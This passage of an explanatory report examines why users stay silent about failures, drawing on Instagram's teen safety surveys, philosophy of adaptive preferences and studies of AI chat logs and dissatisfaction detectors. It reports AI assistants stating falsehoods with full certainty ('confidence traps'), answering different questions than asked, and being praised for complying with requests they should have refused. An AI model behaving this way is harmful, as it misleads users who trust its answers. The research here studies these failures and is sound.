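Most of the silent users may still have done something about the problem. Blocking or muting an account was the most common response, followed by closing the app. Changing privacy settings was the least common, and talking to a parent or close friend was the second least common. Blocking may solve the problem for the person who does it, while the sender moves on to somebody else. Problems also discouraged people from posting. Contact from fake accounts had the smallest effect on posting, but 22.6 per cent of those affected still said it had put them off at least somewhat. They stayed on Instagram but contributed less, which is closer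 to neglect than to contentment.

The researchers asked people how they felt, what they did and whether they felt supported by Instagram, but not whether they had expected reporting to help. That question would have distinguished people who blocked an account because blocking was enough from people who did so because they thought reporting was pointless.

Before 2015, Bejar's team at Facebook built a series of questions that led teenagers who had asked for help to specific advice. At first, 11 per cent of 13- and 14-year-olds completed it. After several revisions, 82 per cent did, even though the later version had more steps and covered more kinds of problem. Bejar concluded that teenagers will go through the steps if the steps help. The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, and it covers only teenagers who had already started to ask for help, so it doesn't show how many of those who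 never asked would have done so.

Meta's replies have changed over time. In 2023 the company told the Associated Press that "user perception surveys" were one part of its safety work and had led to features such as warnings on hurtful comments (Ortutay, 2023, *Former Facebook contractor who emailed Zuckerberg about child safety concerns briefs Congress*). In a 2025 deposition, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" (Reuters, 2026, *Meta survey found 19% of young teen Instagram users saw unwanted nude*). A Meta spokesman also pointed out that the 19 per cent figure came from asking users in 2021, not from reviewing posts, the Shepparton News reported.

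Mosseri has a point about precision. Bejar wrote in a 2021 email that 24.4 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week and that 21.8 per cent had been bullied. Instagram's researchers later revised the first figure down to 13 per cent, and the survey document puts bullying at 14.4 per cent for boys of that age and 8.6 per cent for girls. But reviewing posts can't replace asking people. Bejar testified that in half of the experiences teenagers had flagged as most intense, the content looked harmless to Facebook's staff. A message may be frightening only to someone who knows who sent it. And even if the true share of users with bad experiences were half what the survey found, it would be about fifty times the share who filed a report.

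Companies can also mislead people with surveys or usage figures by choosing whom to count. In 2021 Instagram introduced Take a Break, a reminder that suggests pausing after a set time. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, wrote that more than 90 per cent of the people who used the reminder kept it on. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that at a trial in August 2026, lawyers for several US states produced an internal document showing that at one point only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used it. Mosseri replied that the low uptake became irrelevant once Meta made the feature a default for teenagers in 2024. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reports that the next day Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states, so the trial ended without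 a verdict on how much the company should have disclosed.

### When people no longer want what they can't get

Most of the teenagers who told Instagram about unwanted messages presumably still minded them. Surveys face a harder problem when people have stopped minding.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to the options he believes he has. He loses nothing by going without the grapes, judged by what he now wants. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so Elster thought his indifference was no reason to keep them from him.

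Elster objected to adaptive preferences, which form without the person intending it and tend to reverse when the options change. He didn't object when people deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics and Buddhists do, or learn from experience that something isn't worth having. If somebody lowered the branch, the fox in the fable would probably eat the grapes, but a fox who had tasted them and disliked them would still walk past.

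The economist Amartya Sen argued similarly against measuring welfare by happiness or by whether people get what they want. People who have been poor or oppressed for a long time may adjust their desires to what seems possible and take pleasure in small comforts. One of his examples is a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with about one widow in forty, although widows tended to be more deprived. Sen also noted that people in Kerala, which had the highest life expectancy in India, reported far more illness than people in Bihar, where life expectancy was much lower. People with better schools and clinics may be more likely to recognise an illness and expect treatment for it.

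Sen concluded that researchers should also examine what people are able to do and be, such as whether they can get enough food or live a long life. An AI agent could similarly check how long refunds take, whatever customers say about them.

Next year, Tom won't be resigned in the sense that he is today, because he will no longer feel dissatisfied. But contentment also requires working ways to complain or leave. If the shop would still ignore his complaints and he has nowhere else to buy, he will be satisfied but not content. The shop shouldn't treat his satisfaction as evidence that five weeks is acceptable, since he formed that standard by waiting for the shop.

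Critics object that this reasoning lets outsiders overrule people about their own lives. The philosopher Uma Narayan described veiled women in a religious community in Old Delhi who could list the veil's discomforts and restrictions, but also what they gained by wearing it, including social standing. She thought they were knowingly bargaining within tight limits, so an observer who called them dupes would have misunderstood them. Elizabeth Barnes made a related objection about disability. Many disabled people say their lives go well, and non-disabled people often dismiss this as adaptation. If observers treat satisfaction as a sign of adaptation whenever they wouldn't want the life in question, nothing the satisfied person says can count as evidence that the life is going well.

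The objection is strong against people who use the concept to ignore what others say, and weaker against those who use it as a reason to ask more questions. Serene Khader, another philosopher, keeps the concept but recommends that aid workers who suspect an adaptive preference talk it over with the person instead of deciding for her. The harm done by a mistaken suspicion also depends on the response. If a shop wrongly suspects that Tom has lowered his standards and speeds up his refund, it does him no harm. But an AI agent would be wrong to tell a satisfied customer that she only thinks she is satisfied, because that would insult her.

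### Which questions could separate them

Bruggemann's types and the privacy surveys suggest asking people separately how satisfied they are, what standard they apply and what they expect complaining to achieve. The table gives the expected answers for Maria, Tom today and Tom next year, when he has again been waiting five weeks for a refund.

| Question | Maria | Tom today | Tom next year |
|---|---|---|---|
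| How satisfied are you with the service? | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Satisfied |
| How long should a refund take? | Ten days | Ten days | Five weeks |
| If you reported a problem, would the shop fix it? | Probably | No | No |
| Have you stopped asking for anything you still want? | No | Yes | No |
| Would you like someone to trace your payment today? | No | Yes | Probably |

Maria's answer to the first question differs from the one Tom gives today but not from the one he would give next year. Her answer to the third differs from both of his, but that question isn't enough on its own, because a perfectly happy customer may also doubt that the shop would fix anything. If Maria doubted it too, only her answers to the second and fifth questions would differ from Tom's next year.

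Each of those has a flaw. A customer who would have been happy to wait may still accept a free trace, so accepting it doesn't prove that he had been suppressing a wish for it. Customers' standards are more informative if the operator compares them over time. If new customers think a refund should take ten days and long-standing ones think five weeks, the long-standing ones may have lowered their standards, or the demanding ones may have left, as Hirschman would expect. Asking the same customers in their first month and again a year later would show which had happened, as long as the operator also contacted those who had left.

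The fourth question relies on people noticing that they have given up, but Hiroto and Seligman's helpless students did not report trying less hard. Bejar's preferred question, "Did you get help with what you needed?", is about a result and may be easier to answer accurately. Ines would still say yes until the tenth day. An operator could catch her error by waiting two weeks and asking whether the money had arrived. For Paul, the operator would need to ask how much the answer mattered to him.

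A model in a single chat can't ask all this of a customer who wants to leave. It would do better to ask the one question whose answer would change its reply, such as "When did you post the parcel?" Tom's answer would show that something had gone wrong without making him rate anything or admit that he had lost hope.

An operator can put the full set of questions to a random sample of silent customers, but the resigned ones may not reply, because the company has ignored them before. Instagram surveyed people who were using the app, and almost a third of respondents still dropped out before the last question. Suppose a shop contacts 200 silent customers, 60 reply, and 12 of those 60, or 20 per cent, turn out to be resigned. Among all 200, the share could be anywhere from 6 per cent, if none of the people who didn't reply are resigned, to 76 per cent, if all of them are. Sending the survey to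 another thousand people would leave that range about as wide. Having an independent interviewer phone the 140 who didn't reply would narrow it.

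## Conversation logs: failures that users of AI assistants do not mention

People who ignore surveys still leave a record when they use a chatbot. Tom may never fill in a questionnaire, but the shop has the text of his three chats, along with those of every other customer who never rates or complains. Researchers have searched logs like these for failures that users didn't mention. Logs don't record what users thought, so the researchers had to infer from the text whether an answer was wrong and whether the user noticed. They mostly used other AI models to do this.

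### 100,000 conversations with ChatGPT

The WildChat project gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations without their names. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations, all in English and dated between April 2023 and May 2024. They left out explicit material, attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules, and requests that the AI refused immediately.

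Potts and Sudhof began by reading conversations themselves, but judging a single one could take extensive research, for instance when the user wanted help with complex code. So they had AI models do it in two stages. First, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each read every conversation and marked which of 63 signals they found. Fifty signals concerned the AI, such as a factual error, and 13 concerned the user, such as a correction or a repeated request. Then Opus read a short report of those signals, without the conversation, and decided whether anything had failed and whether the user had reacted.

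Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations.

| Failure | What the user did | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Noticed and reacted, for example by correcting the AI | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | Didn't notice, or didn't react | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | Reacted to some failures but not to others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof say that an operator who looks only for complaints and corrections would catch 12 per cent of the failures. Such an operator should also catch the mixed conversations, which raises the figure to 21 per cent but still leaves nearly four in five failures undetected.

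They sorted the failures into eight types, and one conversation could belong to several. Three types were each more common than visible failures. In a "walkaway", the most common, the user stops writing although the AI hasn't met their goal. In a "silent mismatch", the AI answers a different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that nobody mentions it. In a "confidence trap", the AI states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. In a "death spiral", one of the rarer types, the user keeps correcting the AI and keeps getting much the same answer.

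It is hard to say how far to trust these labels. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed 94 per cent of the time when both did the second stage and 86 per cent when they judged the conversations directly, and Potts and Sudhof chose the method with the higher agreement. But two judges who read the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. The models agreed much less about some of the signals that went into the summary. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.49 on whether the AI had made a factual error and 0.55 on whether it had missed the user's intention. These figures also measure agreement between models, not agreement with people.

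Both authors work at Bigspin AI, an AI company, and Potts is also at Stanford. They recommend their failure types for monitoring AI products, so the company may benefit if operators believe that ordinary monitoring misses most failures. They have published their code and labels, so others can check the work.

### When the user writes only once

In 63 per cent of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Failures in these conversations are invisible almost by definition, because a user who objected would have sent a second message. When users sent more than one message, 50 per cent of failures were invisible. If every failure in a one-message conversation counted as invisible, these conversations account for about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures.

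For most of the invisible failures, the log probably contains only a question and a faulty answer. A user who believed the answer, one who noticed the fault and one who lost interest would all leave the same record.

ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also tested newer models. They took 2,000 one-message conversations and had two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) and two OpenAI models (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4) answer the same messages. Opus found failures in 41.7 per cent of the original answers but in under 10 per cent of the newer models' answers. It still classed most of the newer models' failures as invisible, and the most common types were again walkaways, silent mismatches and confidence traps.

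The drop is large enough that most of it is probably real, although Opus was grading some of its own answers. The finding that failures stayed invisible is much weaker, because the people who wrote these messages never saw the new answers and so could not object or leave. Only conversations between current models and current users could show how often people now leave failures unmentioned.

The models that marked the signals flagged Sonnet 4.6's new answers for going ahead without asking for clarification in 21.7 per cent of cases, down from 39.5 per cent for the original answers, and for making an unstated assumption in 10.0 per cent, down from 15.8 per cent. Sonnet guesses at what people want less often than its predecessors did, but still often enough to produce silent mismatches.

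### Skilled and unskilled users

A second study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026), examined whether people who are good at using AI catch more of its failures. It used about 27,000 conversations from a larger version of WildChat that runs to July 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's skill in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. Refining a request step by step, for example, counted as skilled, and passively accepting whatever the AI produced counted as unskilled. For their main results, Potts and Sudhof removed two large batches of near-identical conversations, one apparently from a bot in a gaming chat group.

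The AI failed in 24 per cent of conversations with the least skilled users and 64 per cent of those with the most skilled. But 85.6 per cent of the first group's failures were invisible, compared with 22.1 per cent of the second group's. In every 1,000 conversations, that comes to roughly the following:

| | Least skilled users | Most skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 240 | 640 |
| Visible failure only | 29 | 378 |
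| Invisible failure only | 205 | 141 |
| Both | 6 | 121 |

The least skilled users objected in about 35 of every 1,000 conversations, and the most skilled in about 500. By Opus's count, failures were less than three times as common with the most skilled users, and much of that difference probably reflects harder tasks. Their tasks averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled. An operator who counted only objections might wrongly conclude that the service works fourteen times better for beginners.

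Skilled users also let at least one failure pass in about 262 out of 1,000 conversations, compared with 211 for the least skilled users (the sum of the last two rows of the table).

Potts and Sudhof also used statistical models to control for task complexity and the conversation's length and subject. Each step up the skill scale roughly doubled the odds that a failure was visible, and raised the odds of a conversation without failures by about 12 per cent. Each extra point of complexity cut the odds that a failure was visible by about 37 per cent. This fits the idea that people often stay silent because they can't spot mistakes in difficult work.

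The link between skill and speaking up is partly circular, though. Passive acceptance was the strongest sign of a less skilled user, so the model often rated users as unskilled because they hadn't objected. It also rated each conversation rather than the person. Tom explained his problem clearly in his first chat and might have earned a moderate rating. He would probably get the lowest rating for typing "ok, thanks" in his third, although by then he knew more about the agent. An experienced user who has given up can therefore get the same rating as a beginner who believes everything.

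Potts and Sudhof recommend that designers encourage users to question answers and push back. This might have helped Ines, who could have asked which card her refund was going to, but Tom had already pushed back twice.

### Half of conversations on Claude.ai hit trouble

Potts and Sudhof's results suggest that most users let failures pass, but a larger study of more recent conversations appears to show the opposite. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's assistant, from 25 April to 9 May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data and classified it with its own tool, which groups similar conversations so that outsiders see only totals. The Stanford researchers wrote the questions and interpreted the results independently.

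The researchers looked for "friction", meaning anything that slows a user's progress towards a goal, including misunderstandings, wrong answers and rounds of clarification. It occurred in 49.7 per cent of conversations. In 78.7 per cent of those, users took active steps to deal with it. Half the time they corrected the AI or supplied what it was missing, and about a fifth of the time they rephrased the request. The rest mostly left the AI to sort out the problem or changed the topic.

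Correcting a factual error led to progress in 76.8 per cent of cases, and challenging the AI's reasoning did so in 81.5 per cent. In the terms of the bank example, *c* is the effort of typing one more message and *p*, the chance of success, is high, so Claude.ai should have fewer resigned users than a support agent that can't trace a parcel. But these rates cover only users who spoke up, and those who stayed silent because they expected no improvement may have been right about their own problems.

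Users seem to stay silent about 79 per cent of failures in one study and to respond to 79 per cent of friction in the other. These findings may conflict largely because the studies counted different things. Suppose an AI gives wrong answers in 400 of 1,000 conversations. Users object in 120 of them. In another 30 they show some sign of trouble, such as abruptly changing the subject, but don't try to fix the problem. In the other 250 they show no sign of trouble.

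| | Wrong answers counted | Users who objected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reader who checks every answer | 400 | 120 | Users are silent about 70% of failures |
| A reader who notices only signs of trouble | 150 | 120 | Users respond to 80% of failures |

Both readers describe the same log correctly. Shao and colleagues' definition includes wrong answers that nobody questioned, but the model used to detect friction would have had to identify those errors without any help from the user. The model also counted difficulties that might not count as failures in the other studies. In 19.4 per cent of the conversations with friction, the user caused it, usually by making too vague a request.

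The users and the products also differed. Potts and Sudhof's main sample came from users of a free service running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and most sent only one message. Claude.ai's users in 2026 had better models, and some were paying subscribers. Even their most trivial tasks averaged 6.5 turns, so they had more chances to object.

*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) gives another reason not to treat WildChat as typical. It compares WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and many of its messages seemed to come from programs repeating the same request. Programs never object to a bad answer, so their messages should raise the rate of silence, while heavy users probably object more than most people do and so should lower it. The automated messages surged after September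 2024, so they matter more for the study of skill than for the earlier sample, which ended in May 2024.

Neither log shows what people do after they leave. Shao and colleagues could count a restart only if it happened within the same chat, and they acknowledge that their figures miss users who abandon the session. Tom's second and third chats would look like unrelated conversations. If he took his question to another company's chatbot, neither company would know the conversations were connected.

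All these figures also depend on how a model labels success. For each question, Shao and colleagues tested the classification on ten WildChat conversations and revised the instructions until the model's labels matched their own. They couldn't check individual conversations from Claude.ai. Ten is very few for a judgment on which people disagree. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether a chatbot had completed the user's task, the two agreed on only 62 per cent of conversations. The model's labels matched one person's on 52 per cent and the other's on 39 per cent. The test deliberately included many unusual cases, and Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that agreement with the model would be 72 to 81 per cent on an ordinary mix of conversations.

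Their model also rated WildChat conversations much more favourably than Opus did. Even for the least active users, it labelled at least 70 per cent of tasks as completed in eight of nine categories, while Opus found failures in 63 per cent of Potts and Sudhof's conversations. The samples differ, but both results could be right, since an AI can write the essay a student asked for and still get a date wrong in it.

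### Leaving because the answer was enough

Search engines had a similar problem with people who left without saying whether they were satisfied. Their operators treated a click on a result as a good sign. *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics* (Khabsa, Crook and colleagues, 2016) explains that a search was at first counted as unsatisfactory if the person clicked nothing and didn't search again. But a person who searches for tomorrow's weather and reads the forecast at the top of the page has no reason to click.

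*Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (Li, Huffman and Tokuda, 2009) introduced the term "good abandonment" for searches like this. The three researchers, who worked at Google, sampled searches from 2008 that people hadn't followed with a click or another search within 24 hours. They read each one and judged whether an ideal results page could have answered it. A currency conversion qualified, but a search for free ringtones didn't, because the person presumably wanted to download one.

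| Country | Abandoned phone searches that a results page could answer | Abandoned computer searches that a results page could answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

These figures are upper limits. Li and colleagues looked at the results Google had shown and judged that the page had clearly or possibly answered 70 per cent of the answerable phone searches and 56 per cent of the answerable computer searches. In one of the remaining searches, someone who wanted the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport into New York left without finding it on the page. Li and colleagues couldn't ask the searchers whether they had got what they wanted, so the lower figures are also outsiders' judgments.

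A chatbot nearly always puts its answer on the page, so good abandonment is probably more common there. Potts and Sudhof tried to exclude it by defining a walkaway as a departure after an answer that doesn't fully meet the user's goal. But the model judging the conversation has to infer that goal. Suppose a café owner asks for ten slogans, gets six, likes the second and closes the window. If the model compares the answer with the request, it will find four slogans missing and may record a walkaway, although she got what she came for.

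The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Intercom's assumed resolutions can include customers who left in disgust, so Intercom and a model that looks for walkaways may give the same departure opposite labels, both without any feedback from the customer.

### Which silences the logs contain

Although none of these studies asked users why they said nothing, the kinds of failure give some clues.

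| What the log shows | Most likely reason for the silence | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts a false answer (confidence trap) | Hasn't noticed, like Ines | Doubted it and checked elsewhere |
| The user accepts an answer to a different question (silent mismatch) | Hasn't noticed | Found it good enough, or didn't want to explain again |
| The user leaves with the goal apparently unmet (walkaway) | Unclear | Got enough, didn't care, went elsewhere or gave up |
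| The user corrects the AI several times, gets the same answer and stops (death spiral) | Has given up, like Tom | Ran out of time or solved the problem alone |

Confidence traps alone outnumbered visible failures in Potts and Sudhof's sample, so they made up more than 12 per cent of all failures. A person who believes a false answer isn't resigned, because she thinks she got what she asked for. But the log can be misleading, because in a one-message conversation the only sign that the user accepted the answer is that she wrote nothing more.

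Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures, where users spoke up, were most strongly associated with software development. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers have the expertise to check the AI's work and are inclined to talk back. A mistake that stops a program from running is also easier to notice than a wrong date in a history essay. This pattern fits unawareness better than resignation, because programmers have as much reason as anyone to give up on a model that keeps failing.

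In their prompt for the judging model, Potts and Sudhof define an invisible failure as one that the user "did not catch" or didn't react to, and they describe such a user as leaving with a false sense of success. That describes Ines but not Tom, who knows he has no refund. An operator who read the 79 per cent as the share of failures that users didn't notice would overlook everyone who noticed and said nothing. Reading it as a measure of resignation would probably be even less accurate.

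The death spiral comes closest to showing somebody give up. It was one of the less frequent types, but a judge who reads each conversation separately will miss it if the attempts are spread over several. Tom spread his over three chats. The first two contain objections and would probably count as visible failures. The third, read alone, might pass as a success. A model with access to all three would have much better evidence of whether he had given up, but it still couldn't be certain. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a study that collected people's thoughts alongside their messages to AI models, found that the two differ and that models have difficulty inferring the thoughts.

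### Asking for less

Some resigned users may never show a death spiral, because they stop making the requests that fail. In *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2023), Xiu, Cheng and colleagues at Apple looked for this among users of a smartphone voice assistant. They took one request from each of about 14,000 users in August 2021, and human reviewers judged about 80 per cent of the answers helpful. The researchers then checked how soon each person used the assistant again.

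People who ask difficult questions may differ from others in how often they use an assistant, so Xiu and colleagues compared users with similar devices, requests and previous activity. After about 24 hours, users who had received an unhelpful answer were 3.2 percentage points less likely to have returned. The gap was widest at that point and was no longer statistically significant after about a week. The researchers suggest that a bad answer particularly discourages people from asking again at the same time on the following days, for example when they want directions to work. The study did not assign bad answers at random, so unmeasured differences between users could explain part of the gap.

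In a second study, Xiu and colleagues followed the requests of 5,000 users for six months. They scored how unusual each request's wording and subject were using perplexity, a measure that is higher when a sentence is harder for a language model to predict. "What is the weather" scored 3.3, while a question about barometric pressure scored 27.1. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful answer to a high-scoring request.

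New users' requests in their first month scored 30 per cent higher on average than those of existing users. The difference shrank over the following months, partly because people with unusual requests left. New users who soon stopped using the assistant had averaged 10.6, compared with 7.5 for those who stayed. The researchers think others adapted by making simpler requests, but the averages don't show how much each process contributed.

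Hicke and Tomlinson followed individuals more closely and found that their habits hardly changed. Copilot's users wrote slightly more complex messages over time, but the range of tasks they brought shrank by about 10 to 30 per cent between the first and last quarters of their use. Some may have stopped asking for things that Copilot did badly, and others may have found the few uses they cared about. Copilot was far more capable than a voice assistant from 2021, so its users may have had less need to simplify their messages.

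Asking for less is close to what psychologists call neglect. A woman who once asked her phone about barometric pressure and now asks only whether it will rain gets more helpful answers than before. If she would still like to know the pressure, she is resigned. If she has come to think that phones are only for simple questions, she may be satisfied. She may also have stopped asking about the pressure because she bought a barometer.

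Her change of habit also lowers the assistant's failure rate. Suppose users make 100 simple requests, of which 10 get unhelpful answers, and 100 unusual ones, of which 30 do. The assistant fails 20 per cent of the time. If users give up making half of the unusual requests, it fails 25 times in 150, or 17 per cent of the time, even though it has not improved.

Satisfaction surveys can drift upwards for a similar reason. If dissatisfied people are less likely to return, a survey of current users reaches too few of them. Let *s* be the true share of satisfied users and *g* the gap between satisfied and dissatisfied users' chances of returning. If the total number of users stays steady, Xiu and colleagues' formula simplifies to

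measured satisfaction = *s* / (1 − *g*(1 − *s*)).

If *s* is 60 per cent and *g* is 0.3, the survey result would be 68 per cent. A gap of 0.3 is far larger than the one they measured after a single bad answer. With a gap of 0.032, the result would be just under 61 per cent, a difference few operators would notice. They didn't measure the gap after a long run of bad answers, which might well be wider.

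Xiu and colleagues recommend surveying everyone who has used the assistant, including people who have stopped using it, and testing it separately on the kinds of requests new users make. New users haven't yet learned what to avoid, so their requests are better evidence of what people want from the assistant than those of long-time users.

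## Detection tests: can a model recognise unspoken dissatisfaction

A log can show that an answer was wrong, but not whether the user minded. To pick out people like Tom, the shop would need a detector that reads a chat and estimates how the customer felt. To test the detector, it would need some chats that someone had already accurately labelled with how the customer felt.

### Who decides whether a user was satisfied

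Researchers often ask outsiders, either people or other models, to read a conversation and judge whether the user was satisfied. Outsiders see only what the user wrote, so they will probably label Tom satisfied when they read his "ok, thanks". A detector trained on that label will learn to do the same. It could agree with the outsiders every time and still miss every customer who, like Tom, is dissatisfied but doesn't say so.

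Researchers' labelling rules can encourage models to read thanks as satisfaction. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists gratitude among nine signs of satisfaction, and *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) treats thanks as a sign that the previous answer satisfied the user. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) classifies "ok thank you!" as appreciation, which it says often comes at the end of a successful exchange.

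In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025) compared outsiders' labels of customers' emotions with the customers' own. They gave 179 people customer-service scenarios and had them chat with what seemed to be an automated agent but was a person typing. Each participant then labelled the emotions in their own first chat, and three outsiders labelled the same chats. The outsiders' agreement with the participants averaged 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When either the participant or an outsider labelled a message as grateful, both did so in 28 per cent of cases, and only the outsider did in 56 per cent. Outsiders also labelled some messages as neutral when the writer had reported annoyance.

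The outsiders also rated how pleasant, intense and "dominant" each message was. They agreed least about dominance, which is roughly how much in control the writer feels. This is discouraging, because perceived control is one of the things that separated satisfied nurses from resigned ones in Büssing's studies.

Agreement between a model and human annotators shows little about whether the users were satisfied. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators compared two conversations and chose the system that the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". The annotators agreed with each other 47.4 per cent of the time, and two AI judges agreed with them 59.0 per cent of the time on average. Dissatisfaction may be harder to recognise than satisfaction. In Shi and colleagues' validation, GPT-4's agreement with human annotators was 0.69 for satisfaction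 and 0.50 for dissatisfaction.

Users' own labels can record disappointment that the text doesn't show, but they aren't fully reliable. One annotator for *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in AI models, happened to relabel a conversation they had taken part in weeks earlier, and reproduced about 80 per cent of the original yes-or-no labels and 60 per cent of the choices between pairs of replies. This is only one person, but it suggests that even a perfect detector wouldn't match users' reports exactly. Self-reports could help a detector find Tom, but not Ines, because she would report that she was satisfied.

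### A test with users' own labels

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether a detector could tell from a user's next message that the previous ChatGPT reply had dissatisfied them. The users had marked the dissatisfying replies themselves. The English data contained 107 conversations and 824 user messages, of which 147 (17.8 per cent) followed a dissatisfying reply.

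Saito and colleagues measured the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve rather than by accuracy, because a detector that always answered "satisfied" would be right 82 per cent of the time without finding any dissatisfied users. The detector ranks messages from most to least likely to have followed a dissatisfying reply. At any point in the list, precision is the share of messages so far that did follow one, and recall is the share of all such messages found so far.

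Suppose a detector ranks ten messages, two of which followed a dissatisfying reply, and these two come first and fourth. Precision is 1/1 when the reader reaches the first and 2/4 when she reaches the second. The average of the two, 75 per cent, is the usual estimate of the area. In general, if *P*<sub>k</sub> and *R*<sub>k</sub> are the precision and recall after *k* messages,

area = Σ (*R*<sub>k</sub> − *R*<sub>k−1</sub>) × *P*<sub>k</sub>.

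A perfect ranking scores 100 per cent, and a random one scores about 17.8 per cent, which is the share of messages that followed a dissatisfying reply.

| Detector | What it read | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Nothing | 17.8% |
| GPT-5.1, given no examples | The user's message | 25.9% |
| Small model trained on labelled messages | The user's message | 33.1% |
| Same small model | Only the AI's reply | 32.0% |
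| Anomaly detection | The user's message | 20.0% |
| Anomaly detection | The user's message and their previous one | 32.8% |

The best scores are nearly twice the chance level but still low. If precision stayed at 33 per cent throughout the list, an operator would have to read about 150 messages to find 50 that followed a dissatisfying reply. It would have to read about 280 if it picked messages at random.

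The small model did almost as well when it read only the AI's reply, without the user's response. It may just have learned which kinds of reply disappoint people, so its 33.1 per cent result is weak evidence that users reveal their feelings in what they write next.

GPT-5.1 did better with the user's message than with the AI's reply, which alone gave 20.3 per cent. When it read both, its score dropped to 19.9 per cent. Saito and colleagues suggest that it mistook ordinary changes of topic for dissatisfaction. The comparison with the small model is somewhat unfair to GPT-5.1, because the prompt asked it for a yes or a no, whereas the small model gave each message a probability. A detector that can't rank the messages it has flagged usually has a smaller area under the curve.

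### Changes in how a user writes

Anomaly detection converts each message into a list of numbers that represent its meaning and style, then flags messages that lie far from their neighbours, so it doesn't need to learn what an unhappy message looks like. The version in the table barely beat chance when given only the user's current message. Adding the previous message raised its score by 12.8 points.

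A change in how someone writes may be informative because people have different habits. A four-word message may mean more from someone who has been writing paragraphs than from someone who always writes four words. Saito and colleagues looked at 30 dissatisfied messages that stood out more when the detector could compare them with the previous message. These averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for messages that stood out regardless of what the detector read, and they differed more in style from what the user had written just before.

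The method misses dissatisfaction when users repeat themselves. One user asked ChatGPT for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, disliked the answer and then asked for "5 more". The two messages were so alike that the method detected nothing abnormal.

Saito and colleagues compared each message only with the one before it in the same conversation, so their method couldn't detect a change that takes days, such as Tom's.

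The anomaly detection result needs to be replicated. Saito and colleagues tried eight versions, and the best of eight will tend to look better than it is. The other seven scored between 21 and 30 per cent when the previous message was included. Each test used about 250 messages, perhaps 44 of them sent after a dissatisfying reply, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and the test data.

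Saito and colleagues also excluded 50 of the original 157 English conversations because the user had stopped writing right after the dissatisfying reply, leaving no next message to analyse. They kept conversations in which users complained openly, such as one where the user told ChatGPT that its new version was longer than the original. The scores therefore mix spoken with unspoken dissatisfaction, and don't cover people who showed their dissatisfaction only by leaving.

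### Feedback that users did write down

Models can also miss dissatisfaction that is visible in the text. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, marking where users praised a reply, corrected it, rephrased their request or asked for something missing. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find this feedback.

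The detector found 35.9 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 61.1 per cent of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. In a log with 100 messages containing feedback, it would miss about 64 and wrongly flag about 23 others. On an easier set of short excerpts that always ended in feedback, it found 69.2 per cent. An operator who tests a detector only on clear examples may therefore overestimate it. Newer models would probably do better, but the researchers assigned the labels, so even a perfect score would mean only that a model detects what an outsider can see.

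Liu and colleagues also found that praise can be a misleading training signal. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and people tended to praise the AI for agreeing to something it should have refused. In a log from a model-comparison site, many users were trying to get the AI to break its rules. In WildChat, by contrast, requests that led to praise were on average the best written, so praise can mean different things on different services.

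They then trained two small models to favour replies that users had praised and avoid those they had criticised. One model's score on a benchmark of difficult requests fell from 26 by between 2 and 5 points. The other's results ranged from almost no change to a large improvement, depending on the log used.

Sentiment analysis, which detects positive or negative feeling in text, captures feedback from more people than rating buttons do. In *Reading Between the Lines*, 372 Google developers sent about 36,000 messages to an internal coding assistant and used the thumbs buttons on 0.6 per cent of the replies. A Gemini model found negative feeling in about 7 per cent of the messages and positive in about 1 per cent. Its labels matched those of two researchers 75 per cent of the time. Thumbs ratings and sentiment were significantly associated, but only 32 messages had both a rating and a sentiment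 that wasn't neutral, which is too few to give a precise error rate.

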